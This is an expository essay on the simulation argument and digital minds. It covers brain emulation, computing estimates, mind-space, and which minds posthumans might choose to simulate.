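# Why posthumans might simulate ancestors, pets and tortured minds

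## Digital minds and the computing power they would need

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and can have conscious experiences. It is doubtful that any exists yet, but philosophers have long asked what people might do with such minds if making them took few resources. They would be easiest to make for a posthuman civilization, one that has most of the technology physical law allows and whose members have abilities far beyond ours. A posthuman with a spare computer could use it to run a great-grandmother going about her day in a simulated village, a dog for company, or a prisoner kept in his cell. The small literature on the subject, mostly in the philosophy of mind and ethics, covers which minds a posthuman would choose to run, why, and what that choice would mean for the minds themselves.

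Her choice matters morally if that mind is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count for its own sake. A dog is a moral patient, so beating it wrongs the dog itself, whereas smashing a stone wrongs at most the stone's owner. Philosophers usually tie this status to the capacity for experience, especially pleasure and suffering, though some argue that a being could have interests without feeling anything. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts on related questions, and most of them doubted that a computer system could have welfare without subjective experience. On that view, the prisoner can be harmed only if it has subjective experience.

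### Emulations and look-alikes

A brain emulation is software that copies the workings of a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. If an emulated prisoner screams when struck, the scream results from a copy of the processes that would have produced it in a living brain. In a video game, the program plays an actor's recorded scream when a prisoner is struck, and nothing in the program corresponds to pain.

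Some cases fall between the recorded scream and the copied brain and are harder to tell apart by observation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) classifies them by what produces a model's behaviour. A model is a simulation if it gives the same outputs as its target for the same inputs, by whatever means. It is an emulation only if it does so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on a person's diary. If the great-grandmother had kept a diary, a model trained on it would write in her style and express her opinions. Asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would most likely invent one, because a diary holds too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that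 there was none.

Writers on posthumans use "simulation" loosely, for any running of minds and their surroundings in software, including emulated brains. This is harmless as long as readers remember that some of these simulations may imitate a mind's behavior without producing a mind.

Some look-alikes may still feel something. The question about the childhood memory shows that the diary model is not the great-grandmother, but it leaves open whether the model has experiences of its own. The experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed gave a median estimate of 70% that some machine-learning system could in principle have experiences. For brain simulations, the median was 88%.

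### Does copying a brain copy its experiences?

Substrate-independence is the thesis that a mind depends on the right processes and not on the material that carries them out. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) assumes only a weak form of it. He assumes that a computer would in fact be conscious if it replicated the computational processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, for instance at the level of individual synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. He does not need the thesis to be a necessary truth, or everything that behaves like a human in every situation to have experiences.

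Neurotransmitters, growth factors and other things in the brain smaller than a synapse plainly affect how people think, as Bostrom grants. But he assumes that these chemicals affect experience only by influencing the brain's computational activity, so a copy that gets this activity right can leave them out. An earlier draft, *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom, 2001), gave individual neurons as the example of sufficient detail. Going down to synapses makes his assumption easier to accept, though it also makes the brain harder to copy.

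Bostrom calls the weak thesis "quite widely accepted", which is roughly fair. In a 2020 survey that Caviola and Saad cite, about 36% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, the view that what makes a state conscious is the role it plays. This was the most popular answer. One can also hold the weak thesis without being a functionalist. David Chalmers thinks that consciousness is something over and above the physical facts, but that by natural law any system with the right organization has it.

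In his best-known argument that experience does not require living tissue, Chalmers imagines surgeons gradually replacing a person's neurons, one at a time, with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the old neurons did. The person would behave the same throughout and go on reporting the taste of coffee. If experience did require living tissue, it would have to fade or vanish somewhere along the way while the person kept insisting, apparently sincerely, that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds such a complete split between experience and thought hard to believe. Because the argument rests on this implausibility, someone who is prepared to believe in the split can resist it.

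Those who favour a biological account of consciousness are often prepared to deny that a simulated brain would be conscious. John Searle pointed out that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet and a simulated stomach doesn't digest pizza, and he saw no reason to expect a simulated brain to produce consciousness. Anil Seth adds that brains evolved to keep bodies alive, that feelings are closely tied to regulating a body that could die, and that a program has no metabolism to maintain. The obvious reply to Searle is that a simulated calculator really does add. Whether consciousness is more like digestion or addition is disputed, so neither comparison shows much on its own. Several of the surveyed experts said that there is no evidence for a biological requirement. That is true. Every being that we are confident is conscious is a living animal, but we would expect this whether or not consciousness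 required biology.

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, leads to a narrower objection. It holds that a physical system is conscious to the degree that its parts, by acting on one another, form a whole whose causal powers exceed those of the parts taken separately. The measure of this, called phi, depends on the hardware, whatever program it runs. An ordinary processor has a very low phi because its physical parts affect each other in few and narrow ways. According to the theory, an emulation of the great-grandmother on such a machine could therefore talk exactly as she did without being conscious. The theory does allow minds in silicon, since a neuromorphic computer, whose physical wiring imitates that of a brain, might have a high enough phi. Its supporters can therefore accept most of Chalmers's operation, in which physical parts replace physical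 parts, and object only to moving the whole network into software on a general-purpose machine.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that, under integrated information theory, a large, regular grid of simple logic gates that does nothing of interest could be more conscious than a human being. Tononi accepted this consequence, but many others took it as a refutation. If the theory is right, a posthuman could decide whether her simulated people were conscious by choosing the hardware they ran on. If a strict biological account is true, the simulated prisoner would not be conscious on any computer, and the moral worry about cruelty to simulated minds largely disappears. I don't think either view has been refuted, so the weak thesis remains an assumption, though a respectable one.

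### The computing power

If the assumption holds, the computing power needed to simulate the great-grandmother depends on how many operations per second it takes to run a human brain. Bostrom gives two estimates. The first comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist, who started with the nervous tissue in the retina that sharpens contrast, which engineers already understood and had reproduced in a computer. Scaling up to the whole brain, he got about 10^14 operations per second (a 1 followed by fourteen zeros). Bostrom's own estimate multiplies the number of synapses by how often they fire, which gives 10^16 to 10^17. For example, 86 billion neurons with about 5,000 synapses each and a generous 100 signals per second at each synapse give about 4 × 10^16.

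More recent estimates are similar. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain would take 0.3 million to 4 million operations per second for each neuron, depending on how simple the model neuron is. At the same rate, a human brain would need roughly 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 operations per second. The true requirement could be much higher if the inner workings of synapses and of the neuron's branches matter. It could also be lower, since brains probably use many noisy neurons for work that a few reliable components could do.

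The great-grandmother also needs a world, but simulating it takes little computing power compared with simulating her cortex, because her senses deliver at most about 10^8 bits per second. Simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level is infeasible, but Bostrom observes that a simulator, the person or machine running the simulation, need only keep the inhabitants from noticing anything wrong. The simulator can leave the inside of the Earth empty, represent distant stars roughly, and fill in microscopic detail when somebody looks through a microscope. If an inhabitant does notice an anomaly, the simulator can edit that person's memory, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again.

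So nearly all the cost lies in the brains, and Bostrom can estimate the price of an ancestor simulation covering the entire mental history of humankind by multiplying four numbers:

100 billion people × 50 years each × 30 million seconds a year × 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second

The first three figures multiply to 1.5 × 10^20 seconds of human life, and multiplying that by the last gives 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37 operations. The paper gives 10^33 to 10^36, which is too low by a factor of 15. Bostrom made the same multiplication error in the 2001 draft, where he also counted only 3 million seconds in a year. By 2003 he had corrected the length of the year, which raised the total tenfold, but not the multiplication.

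Bostrom's argument has a wide margin for error because the computers he has in mind are so large. He cites Robert Bradbury's rough estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations per second, using only mechanisms that engineers already understand. Even at the highest figure for the brain, such a machine could simulate all of human mental history in fifteen millionths of a second. Bostrom's claim that it would need less than a millionth of a second is wrong at that end of the range, but the error doesn't affect his conclusion. Much larger errors wouldn't either. If a brain needed a million times more computation than his highest estimate, and the computer were a million times slower than Bradbury thought, simulating all of that history would take about half a year.

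Eric Drexler, an engineer known for work on nanotechnology, outlined a computer no bigger than a sugar cube that could carry out 10^21 instructions each second, though its power supply and cooling would take up extra room. Counting an instruction as an operation, it could run ten thousand human brains in real time at 10^17 operations per second each. The planetary machine could run 10^25 brains at once, a hundred trillion times the number of people in Bostrom's history. Bostrom uses this abundance in his simulation argument, which concerns the odds that we are simulated ourselves, but the same computing power could also simulate pets and prisoners. Each additional mind would use so little of a posthuman's computing power that this limit would do little to restrain anyone who wanted to make a great many.

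### Where brain emulation stands

Emulating a brain takes more than computing power. Researchers must also record what its neurons do, map how they connect, and build a working model from both. Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people in the world working directly on this goal. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while distinguishing each cell. The closest anyone has come is about 80%, in the larval zebrafish.

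Mapping has gone faster. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) describes a complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of the male fruit fly's central nervous system. It has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections and is the largest such map so far. Januszewski and Jain also write that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach". The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work, but at that price a human brain would still cost more than $8 trillion. Zanichelli and colleagues find that the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains are now memory and the speed at which chips exchange data, whereas Bostrom thought memory no more of an obstacle than processing speed.

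The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a wiring diagram gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of each cell. One well-known model of the fly brain gave every neuron identical properties and set the strength of all connections with a single constant, yet it reproduced some simple behaviours. After the male fly's connectome was released, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. Added software produced most of the behaviour in many of these demonstrations, but some viewers worried that people were torturing the flies. Mineault replied that nobody had uploaded a fly and that these virtual brains are not conscious. Nobody can prove that they are not conscious, but the weak form of substrate-independence does not support the worry, because it depends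 on fine detail that the models lack.

A virtual animal that walks convincingly is poor evidence that a copy of its own brain is controlling it. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain and showed it steering a virtual body, although its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the fly as "still very much a work-in-progress". The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that two weeks later another group used a network based on a worm's connectome to make a fly's body walk.

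The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) estimates that full emulation will take three to eight years for the zebrafish and fruit fly, and probably a few decades for the human brain. These are the hopes of people in the field, and the record of large brain projects is not encouraging. Stanford researchers now plan a "digital twin" of the human brain, trained on five years of data that they have yet to collect. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it is useful or feasible. Even if the project succeeds, a model that only predicts brain recordings would be more like a record of a person than the person.

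Experts on digital minds are more confident that such minds are possible than that one will exist by any given date. In the survey by Caviola and Saad, the median estimate was 90% that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% that someone will eventually create one. The respondents gave a 20% chance of this happening by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. They answered in early 2025, before much of the recent progress in AI, so their estimates of timing are probably more out of date than their estimates of whether digital minds are possible. Caviola and Saad also warn that the survey likely overrepresented people who find digital minds plausible or important.

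The respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience, but gave them only a 15% chance of being the first digital minds, compared with 50% for machine-learning systems. Bostrom's argument does not depend on when the posthuman stage arrives, and would work equally well if that stage were hundreds of thousands of years away. By then a simulator could presumably build either kind of mind, and a copy of a human brain would be one of a vast number of options.

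## Why simulators might choose minds close to their own

A posthuman would have to choose which minds to run, because she could not run every mind she knew how to build. We might expect her to choose minds much like her own, since those are the ones she would care about and know how to make. But a mind that resembles hers in one way may be very different in another.

### Mind-space

Mind-space is the set of all possible minds, arranged so that similar minds lie close together. The idea comes from the computer scientist Aaron Sloman's 1984 paper "The structure of the space of possible minds". According to Ball (2022) in *The Book of Minds*, Sloman wanted researchers to stop looking for a single boundary between things that have minds and things that don't. Infants differ from adults, dogs from chimpanzees, and all of them from machines. Even two identical computers can behave differently if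 they run different programs. Sloman proposed sorting minds by what they can and cannot do, such as recognizing a face. He expected this to produce many dimensions, with gaps in between, rather than a single scale from thermostats to humans. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, lists Sloman's dimensions, which include whether a mind can model other minds and whether it can put off a goal.

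The best-known map of possible minds is a diagram by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008). It shows all of humanity as a tiny dot inside an ellipse of minds that may be much smarter than us but are still people in a sense we would recognize. The ellipse sits inside a larger volume of posthuman minds, which such people might grow into, and everything else that could count as a mind lies outside that volume. Yudkowsky used the map to discourage generalizations about minds. If we consider only minds that a trillion bits can specify, a claim about all of them has about two to the trillionth power chances to be false. That figure is too high, because it counts every trillion-bit string, and nearly all of them are gibberish.

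Yampolskiy also treats minds as programs, and argues that there are infinitely many. Take a mind whose favourite number is 7, copy it, and change the number to 8, then to 9, and so on. The proof works if memory is unlimited, but it also shows that much of this variety is worthless to anyone choosing a mind, since no simulator would care whether her great-grandmother preferred 8 or 9. Yampolskiy writes that the differences among the 100 billion or so humans who have ever lived are trivial compared with the full range of possible minds.

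The distance between two minds on such a map depends on which features one compares. Yudkowsky wrote that two artificial minds might have less in common than a person and a petunia, which at least share ATP synthase, a molecular machine found in the cells of animals, plants and bacteria. A reader, Phil Goetz, replied that by the same reasoning, two works of literature from different countries could be less alike than *Hamlet* and an English restaurant menu, which both contain the word "the". Goetz agreed that mind-space is very large but objected to measuring distance by shared parts. His objection also applies to anyone who predicts that a simulator will choose "nearby" minds without saying what makes them near.

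### Four kinds of closeness

At least four kinds of closeness could matter to a simulator. Two minds are close in architecture if similar parts do similar work in both. They are close in values if they want similar things, and close in descent if one derives from the other or both derive from a recent common source. Finally, a mind may count as close to the simulator if she can understand it. Yampolskiy proposes that one mind understands how another functions if it can predict the other's output with high accuracy.

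Suppose the simulator began as an emulation of a human brain and has since enlarged her mind many times over. The table shows how close four other minds would be to hers.

| Mind | Architecture | Values | Descent | Can she understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | Fairly close | Some overlap, such as food and company | Distant common ancestor | Easily |
| A human of today | Close, unless she has rebuilt herself | Considerable overlap, at least at first | Forebear, or a relative of one | Easily |
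| An alien of posthuman intellect | Probably far | Unknown | None | Perhaps only in part |
| An edited copy of an ancestor | Close | Whatever she has made them | Direct | Easily, apart from side effects of the editing |

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay guessed that cats would lie near humans on a map of possible minds, because both have an amygdala, a prefrontal cortex and a cerebellum. Dogs have them too. An alien could be the simulator's equal in intellect and her best partner in conversation, and still be further from her than a dog in architecture and descent. If Bostrom is right that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goals, she also could not infer the alien's values from its intellect.

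Editing a simulated ancestor can separate descent from values. Suppose a simulator copies her great-grandmother's brain and changes it so that the copy no longer minds being watched, or adores whoever is watching. The copy still has her great-grandmother's memories and nearly all of her wiring, but the simulator chose its values, and the original might have found them repellent. Editing could give a simulator ancestors whose opinions she likes, but she might doubt that they were still related to her.

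Understanding, unlike the other kinds of closeness, can be one-sided. A posthuman might predict a dog's every move while the dog understood none of hers. Yampolskiy points out that a human mind has a finite number of states, so a human could never fully understand a mind with far more of them. A posthuman would not face this limit in understanding us. In this sense, almost every mind simpler than hers could be close to her, including many that are nothing like her own.

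### The argument from closeness

Most simulated minds should resemble their simulators if three premises hold. The first is that simulators care more about minds they can relate to. The second is that they have data about such minds and working designs for them. The third is that minds picked at random from mind-space would be hard to find and dull to watch.

The evidence for the premise about caring comes from human beings. Most novels are about people, and when they are about rabbits or robots, those characters usually talk and worry as people do. It is much less clear that posthumans would share this taste. Mindplex's *The Astonishing Vastness of Mind Space* (2023) writes the moral concerns of a superhuman simulator as a sum of each human concern, multiplied by some factor, plus an unknown term X for concerns that no human has. The premise assumes that X is small, so that the simulator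 cares about roughly what we care about, only more strongly. If X is large, we can't infer from human sympathies which minds would interest her. The formula doesn't determine the size of X, and it leaves out the possibility that some human concerns shrink to nothing.

Even humans do not always choose minds they can relate to. Researchers who hope to copy brains have started with worms, flies and larval fish, largely because small brains are easier to map.

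The premise about data and designs is better supported. LessWrong's *Mind design space* observes that we can say a good deal about a human we have never met. That person almost certainly feels happiness, sadness and anger, can probably see and hear, and speaks a language. Humans share these traits because they share an evolutionary past. A simulator who had scanned a few thousand human brains in detail would therefore know much of what she needed to build a billion more. That knowledge might not help her at all with a mind that had evolved on another planet.

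A civilization can also build only a tiny part of all possible minds. In the discussion thread that MinibearRex (2012) opened on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader asked about the artificial minds that a civilization like ours could in practice discover or invent in the near term. These would presumably be close to the designs the civilization already had, but those designs need not resemble their makers. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey thought the first digital minds were likelier to come from machine learning than from brain simulation. A civilization that started with machine learning would have working designs that resembled its own members in some respects, perhaps in being easy to talk to, but had a very different architecture. Familiar designs would also lose their advantage as posthumans learned to build other kinds of minds.

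Finding minds at random is hopeless. In principle one could count upwards through the integers, read each one as a program, and keep those that turned out to be minds. Yampolskiy describes this procedure and notes that, by Rice's theorem, no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. One can get around the theorem by giving each program a time limit, but the number of programs is a worse problem. Even the planet-sized computer, with its 10^42 operations per second, could not perform one operation for every 200-bit program in a billion years, and 200 bits is only 25 characters of text, vastly shorter than a program for anything like a human mind.

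Nobody would search at random, though. A simulator who wanted strange minds could let them evolve in an artificial world, or start with a familiar mind and alter it step by step. She would run into Sloman's gaps, where a small change produces something that no longer works, but evolution faced the same gaps and still produced the octopus. The octopus also shows that strange minds need not be dull. So the premise about random minds shows only that simulators will not choose at random, not that they will choose minds like their own.

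The argument also relies on different kinds of closeness at different points. Sympathy depends mostly on closeness in values and understanding, while data and designs depend on closeness in architecture and descent. For a posthuman who was human a century ago, people are close in all four senses, and the argument is fairly persuasive. It is weaker for one who has spent a million years rebuilding herself. Her archives may still hold many human brains, but she may now sympathize with other kinds of minds instead. A machine civilization might have complete records of humanity but no sympathy for it.

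### Other posthumans are closer still

If simulators prefer minds like their own, a posthuman should prefer posthumans. Bostrom describes posthumans as "no longer unambiguously human", in a passage that Birch quotes in *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism*. On Yudkowsky's map, most posthuman minds lie well outside the human dot. Humans might be to them roughly what the ancestors we share with chimpanzees are to us. Some people would love to see those ancestors alive, but few would choose them as companions.

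A posthuman might have reasons to simulate humans rather than other posthumans. She can already meet her peers, so she might use simulations for what her own society lacks, as people keep fish in aquariums. A simulated posthuman might also cause trouble, since it could recognise the simulation and argue for its release. These points are reasonable, but they abandon the argument that simulators would choose minds close to their own. They appeal instead to human minds being scarce or manageable, and both reasons would favour simulating dogs just as well.

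A better reply is that posthumans may differ in how much they have changed. Some might be former humans who kept most of their old character and gained only memory and speed. Even those who changed a great deal could still be curious about their origins. Biologists would eagerly watch the first cells form because we descend from them, although biologists have far less in common with those cells than a posthuman would have with us.

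Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give to doubts about motive. David Chalmers uses the term "sim blockers" for conditions that would prevent many conscious, humanlike simulated minds from existing. One such condition is that simulators would not care to make them. Chalmers (2024), replying to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, notes that Godfrey-Smith offers this reason only very briefly and gives more space to doubts about whether such minds are feasible. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios*, quotes Chalmers as saying that these blockers are less likely than Godfrey-Smith supposes. Neither philosopher can have much evidence about motive, because we have never observed a posthuman's tastes and humans are only one species.

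### Invented people

A preference for minds close to her own may also lead a posthuman to simulate people other than her ancestors. If she can relate to human beings, she can relate to invented ones too, and her actual ancestors are a tiny fraction of the people she could simulate. She might need only one simulation to learn what happened in the past, or a few to cover rival theories, but she could invent new worlds without limit. People asked today what they would do with such power often say that they would rather make a new world than repeat an old one.

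This could weaken the step from "minds like ours" to "our ancestors", but not the conclusion that simulated minds will resemble their simulators, because invented humans would resemble the simulators as much as historical ones would. Still, we can't infer what share of simulated minds will be our ancestors from their share of all possible minds. Real history is a tiny fraction of the stories films could tell, yet many films are set in it because audiences care about what really happened.

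The researcher Brian Tomasik, in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016), assumes that about one ten-thousandth of all computed experience will belong to ancestor simulations. He thinks this is probably too high as a best guess, but it allows for a small chance that posthumans will be very enthusiastic about simulating their ancestors. For instance, a 0.05% chance that they devote 20% of all experience to ancestors is enough to give one ten-thousandth on average. This average is a poor prediction of what any particular civilization will do, since in the example a civilization almost certainly simulates few or no ancestors and has a very small chance of simulating an enormous number.

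### Aliens and machines

Some simulators might run human minds without finding them congenial. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, argue that if we are simulated, aliens are more likely to be responsible than our own descendants. They say any advanced civilization would want to solve the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody sees signs of other civilizations in so large a universe, and could do so by simulating many young civilizations and counting how many survive. A powerful machine might likewise simulate the period in which people build such machines, to learn what other machines are likely to exist. Aliens might even find human DNA on Earth long after our extinction and recreate us from it. Or Earth may never have existed outside a computer, and we may be the result of an intelligence testing different starting conditions for evolution.

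Such simulators would choose situations to study, and the minds would come with them. Likeness would still matter. An alien studying how civilizations fail would want ones whose circumstances resembled its own early history, and a machine that humans built would be studying its makers, to whom it is close by descent. But neither would need to feel any sympathy for the minds it ran. If closeness in values were the only reason to run human minds, the people inside could hope for some sympathy from whoever ran them, but an alien that only wanted statistics would give them no reason for that hope.

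Turchin and colleagues turn this into a broader version of Bostrom's simulation argument. They argue that either we live in a simulation, or simulations are absent or extremely rare in the whole universe. Even if all our descendants refused to run simulations, we could still be in one, because somebody else might run them.

The weak point in Turchin and colleagues' argument is that aliens might simulate few minds like ours. A participant in the online discussion *Simulation Argument errors* realized that Bostrom's calculation concerns the fraction of human-type experiences that are simulated. An alien that simulates only its own kind, or other aliens quite unlike us, does not increase that fraction. Suppose an alien civilization divides its simulations equally among a million kinds of creature, including humans. A million such civilizations would run only as many human minds as one civilization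 that used the same resources to simulate humans alone. A large or infinite universe may contain that many. The argument therefore requires alien simulators to be very numerous or to have some special reason to simulate creatures like us.

### Cheap minds and costly ones

Turchin and colleagues also hold that simulations that need less computation should outnumber those that need more. They compare this to people seeing far more nuclear explosions on a screen than in reality. A simulator's interest in a kind of mind then determines how much computation she gives it, and the number of such minds she runs also depends on how much computation each one needs.

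Suppose a human mind takes 10^17 operations per second and a posthuman mind takes 10^23. The human figure is at the top of Bostrom's range and within that of Turchin and colleagues, who give 10^15 to 10^20. The posthuman figure is only an assumption for the sake of the example. The ratio of human to posthuman minds is then

(spending on human minds ÷ spending on posthuman minds) × (10^23 ÷ 10^17)

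If the simulator divides her computing power equally between human and posthuman minds, she gets a million human minds for each posthuman one. If she cares a thousand times more about posthumans and gives them a thousand times more computing power, humans still outnumber them by a thousand to one. On the planet-sized computer, she could give all but a millionth of the capacity to her own kind and still run about 10^19 minds of each sort. Minds unlike her own can therefore outnumber minds like hers if they need much less computing power, even when she is far less interested in them.

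The same arithmetic makes humans a less likely choice if simulators can run minds that need less computation. If each fly neuron takes as much computation as Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for a mouse neuron, simulating a fruit fly's 166,000 neurons would take between 5 × 10^10 and 7 × 10^11 operations per second. The computation needed for one human mind could then run at least 140,000 flies. Simulators who cared only about saving computation would run swarms of insects, if insects have minds at all, while those who cared only about how interesting a mind is would run posthumans. They would favor humans only if they had enough interest in humans in particular to make up for both disadvantages. Most video games already combine a few elaborate characters with many simple monsters, although none of these characters is likely to feel anything.

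It is also uncertain whether minds should count equally. Tomasik weights experience by its complexity, so that a mind with 46 times as much experience in a year as a typical human counts as 46 humans. By that measure, a posthuman with a million times as much experience as a human would count as much as a million humans. Turchin and colleagues consider a related idea, that the odds of being one mind rather than another depend on the energy used to compute each mind. If all the minds run on equally efficient hardware, equal amounts of computation then give equal odds, and minds that need less computation lose their advantage. When they estimate which simulations are most common, however, they set this idea aside and count each run once. The number of minds still matters a good deal to anyone worried about cruelty, because a million imprisoned humans are a million victims even if a posthuman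 prisoner would have suffered more than any one of them.

A simulator may also stop wanting more minds even if each one takes little computing power, a possibility the example leaves out. A historian might want to simulate one village a few hundred times with small changes, and have no use for another trillion villagers however little computing power they took. Choosing human minds that are easy to run would then save her computing power without increasing their number. Ease of running increases the number of minds most when the simulator needs many of them, as an alien would when trying to measure how often civilizations destroy themselves.

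## Ancestor simulations and the argument that someone would run them

Philosophers have paid more attention to simulations of posthumans' own ancestors than to any other human minds posthumans might run, because Bostrom built his simulation argument on them. In *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) define an ancestor simulation as one that a posthuman civilization might run of its own history, or of variations on it, with brains simulated in enough detail to be conscious. A simulated history in which Napoleon won at Waterloo qualifies, as long as the people in it are conscious. An accurate film about someone's great-grandmother's village does not, and neither does a game whose villagers follow a script.

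A simulator can run an ancestor simulation without bringing back anybody in particular. If she wants her own great-grandmother, she has to recreate that specific woman. If she only wants to know how people lived in 1900, any villagers typical of the period will do. An invented past, such as a human kingdom on a planet with two suns, doesn't have to match real history at all.

In 2001 Bostrom used the term more loosely, for any simulation containing minds with human-like experiences, which would include the kingdom. Emlyn O'Regan (2001) read it similarly and noted that reviving one's real ancestors would then be a special case. But *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (Bostrom 2025) gives a reason to keep the term narrow, explaining that Bostrom concentrated on ancestors because the method is more solid for them. The argument requires us to reason as if we might be anyone in a certain group, which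 is harder to justify when the group includes minds very different from ours.

### The formula

Bostrom wants to know what fraction of all people with human-type experiences live in simulations. He calls this fraction f_sim and derives it from three other quantities:

- f_p is the fraction of civilizations at our technological level that survive to become posthuman.
- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilizations with an interest in running ancestor simulations, either as a whole or through a few members who can afford to run many.
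- N_I is the average number of ancestor simulations that an interested civilization runs.

Suppose that H people, on average, live in a civilization before it becomes posthuman. Each ancestor simulation replays that whole history, so it contains another H people. For every H people in real histories there are then f_p × f_I × N_I × H people in simulated ones. H cancels out, which leaves

f_sim = f_p f_I N_I / (f_p f_I N_I + 1)

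The 1 in the denominator stands for the real history.

Suppose that one civilization in a hundred becomes posthuman (f_p = 0.01), that one posthuman civilization in a thousand is interested in running ancestor simulations (f_I = 0.001), and that each interested one runs a million of them (N_I = 1,000,000). These multiply to 10, so f_sim is 10/11, or about 91%. Out of 100,000 civilizations, 1,000 become posthuman and only one of those runs simulations, but its million simulated histories outnumber the 100,000 real ones by ten to one.

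A million is a low figure for N_I. Even at the highest estimate of the computing power a brain requires, the planet-sized computer could run a million complete histories in about 15 seconds and a trillion in about half a year. If N_I is a trillion, f_sim stays below 1% only if f_p times f_I is less than about one in a hundred trillion. Franco Vazza argued in 2025 that astrophysics makes it nearly impossible for us to be living in a simulation, but Bostrom replies that such criticism assumes everything is simulated, which he never proposed.

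With N_I so large, f_sim must be close to one unless f_p or f_I is close to zero. At least one of these statements is therefore true:

1. Almost no civilizations at our level become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in running ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all people with our kind of experiences live in simulations.

People often forget the first two statements in Bostrom's argument. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, describes him as concluding that simulated beings would vastly outnumber the original population, but he concludes this only for the case in which both statements are false.

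### From the fraction to ourselves

Even if the third statement is true, it takes another step to conclude that we are probably in a simulation. Bostrom's published paper, *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, supplies that step with what he calls a bland indifference principle. If a fraction x of people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and nothing we know suggests which group we belong to, then our confidence that we live in one should be x. He compares this to carrying a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If 91% of people carry it and you haven't taken a test, you should be 91% confident that you carry it, even though the carriers all lead different lives.

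Being able to see what is in your kitchen drawers is a poor reason for confidence that you are not simulated. The argument would be that no record of the contents will reach the posthumans, so none of their simulations will reproduce them. But every simulated person could look into a drawer and argue in the same way. The drawer example still raises the question of which facts we should set aside when we ask who we might be. Birch objects that the simulation argument depends on selective scepticism, because we have to doubt our ordinary beliefs about where we are while still trusting what we have learned about computers.

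Bostrom replies that if we are in a simulation, the third statement is true, and if we aren't, our evidence about computers is sound and the argument holds. This defends the claim that one of the three statements is true, but it gives less support to the claim that we are probably simulated, because the second half of the reply supposes that we aren't.

The formula also wrongly uses the same H for every civilization, a flaw Bostrom and Kulczycki found eight years after publication. Suppose that in the example above, each civilization that runs no simulations has a hundred times as many people as the one that does. Then f_sim falls from 10/11 to about 1/11, although f_p, f_I and N_I haven't changed.

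Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs to the simulation argument. The first assumes that civilizations without ancestor simulations don't have astronomically larger populations before the posthuman stage than civilizations with them. In their example, the limit is a factor of a million. If simulating civilizations have about 100 billion people each, the others would have to average more than 100 million billion to break the assumption, which is equivalent to 20 billion people alive at any time for some 100 million years. The second repair counts only people at a particular point in history, such as the person whose birth was the billionth closest to the making of the first one-megahertz processor. Each civilization has at most one such person, however long it lasts.

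Wehr (2017) tried to express both repairs in formal logic and found errors in each. Wehr corrected the errors but judged the resulting arguments much less impressive than they had first appeared, partly because the originals use vague words for very large and very small quantities. The worked example avoids that vagueness and shows that the argument depends on how far N_I exceeds everything else.

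### What "almost no posthumans" would require

The second statement, that posthumans have better things to do, requires extraordinary agreement among them, although it may sound modest. If N_I is a trillion and one civilization in a hundred becomes posthuman, then f_sim stays below 1% only if fewer than about one posthuman civilization in a trillion runs ancestor simulations. A civilization also counts as interested if even a few of its members are willing and able to run them. Suppose a civilization has a billion members able to run ancestor simulations, and each has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of wanting to. About 63% of such civilizations would contain at least one member who wanted to.

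So either practically nobody with the means wants to run ancestor simulations, or practically every civilization reliably prevents those who do. Bostrom (2009), in *The Simulation Argument*, calls this a strong convergence among technologically mature civilizations. The members of a civilization would not be fully independent. They might share an upbringing or a government, or be parts of one mind, and then a single decision could settle the matter for all of them. Convergence is easier to believe if most posthuman civilizations are like that, but nearly all of them would still have to decide against ancestor simulations.

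Bostrom suggests a few things that might produce such agreement. One is a moral prohibition, which civilizations might all adopt if they came to think that ancestor simulations are wrong because the people inside them suffer. He doubts that creating a human race is wrong, since we tend to place great value on the existence of our own. Even a justified prohibition would be hard to enforce completely, just as no human society has eliminated murder, though nearly all forbid it.

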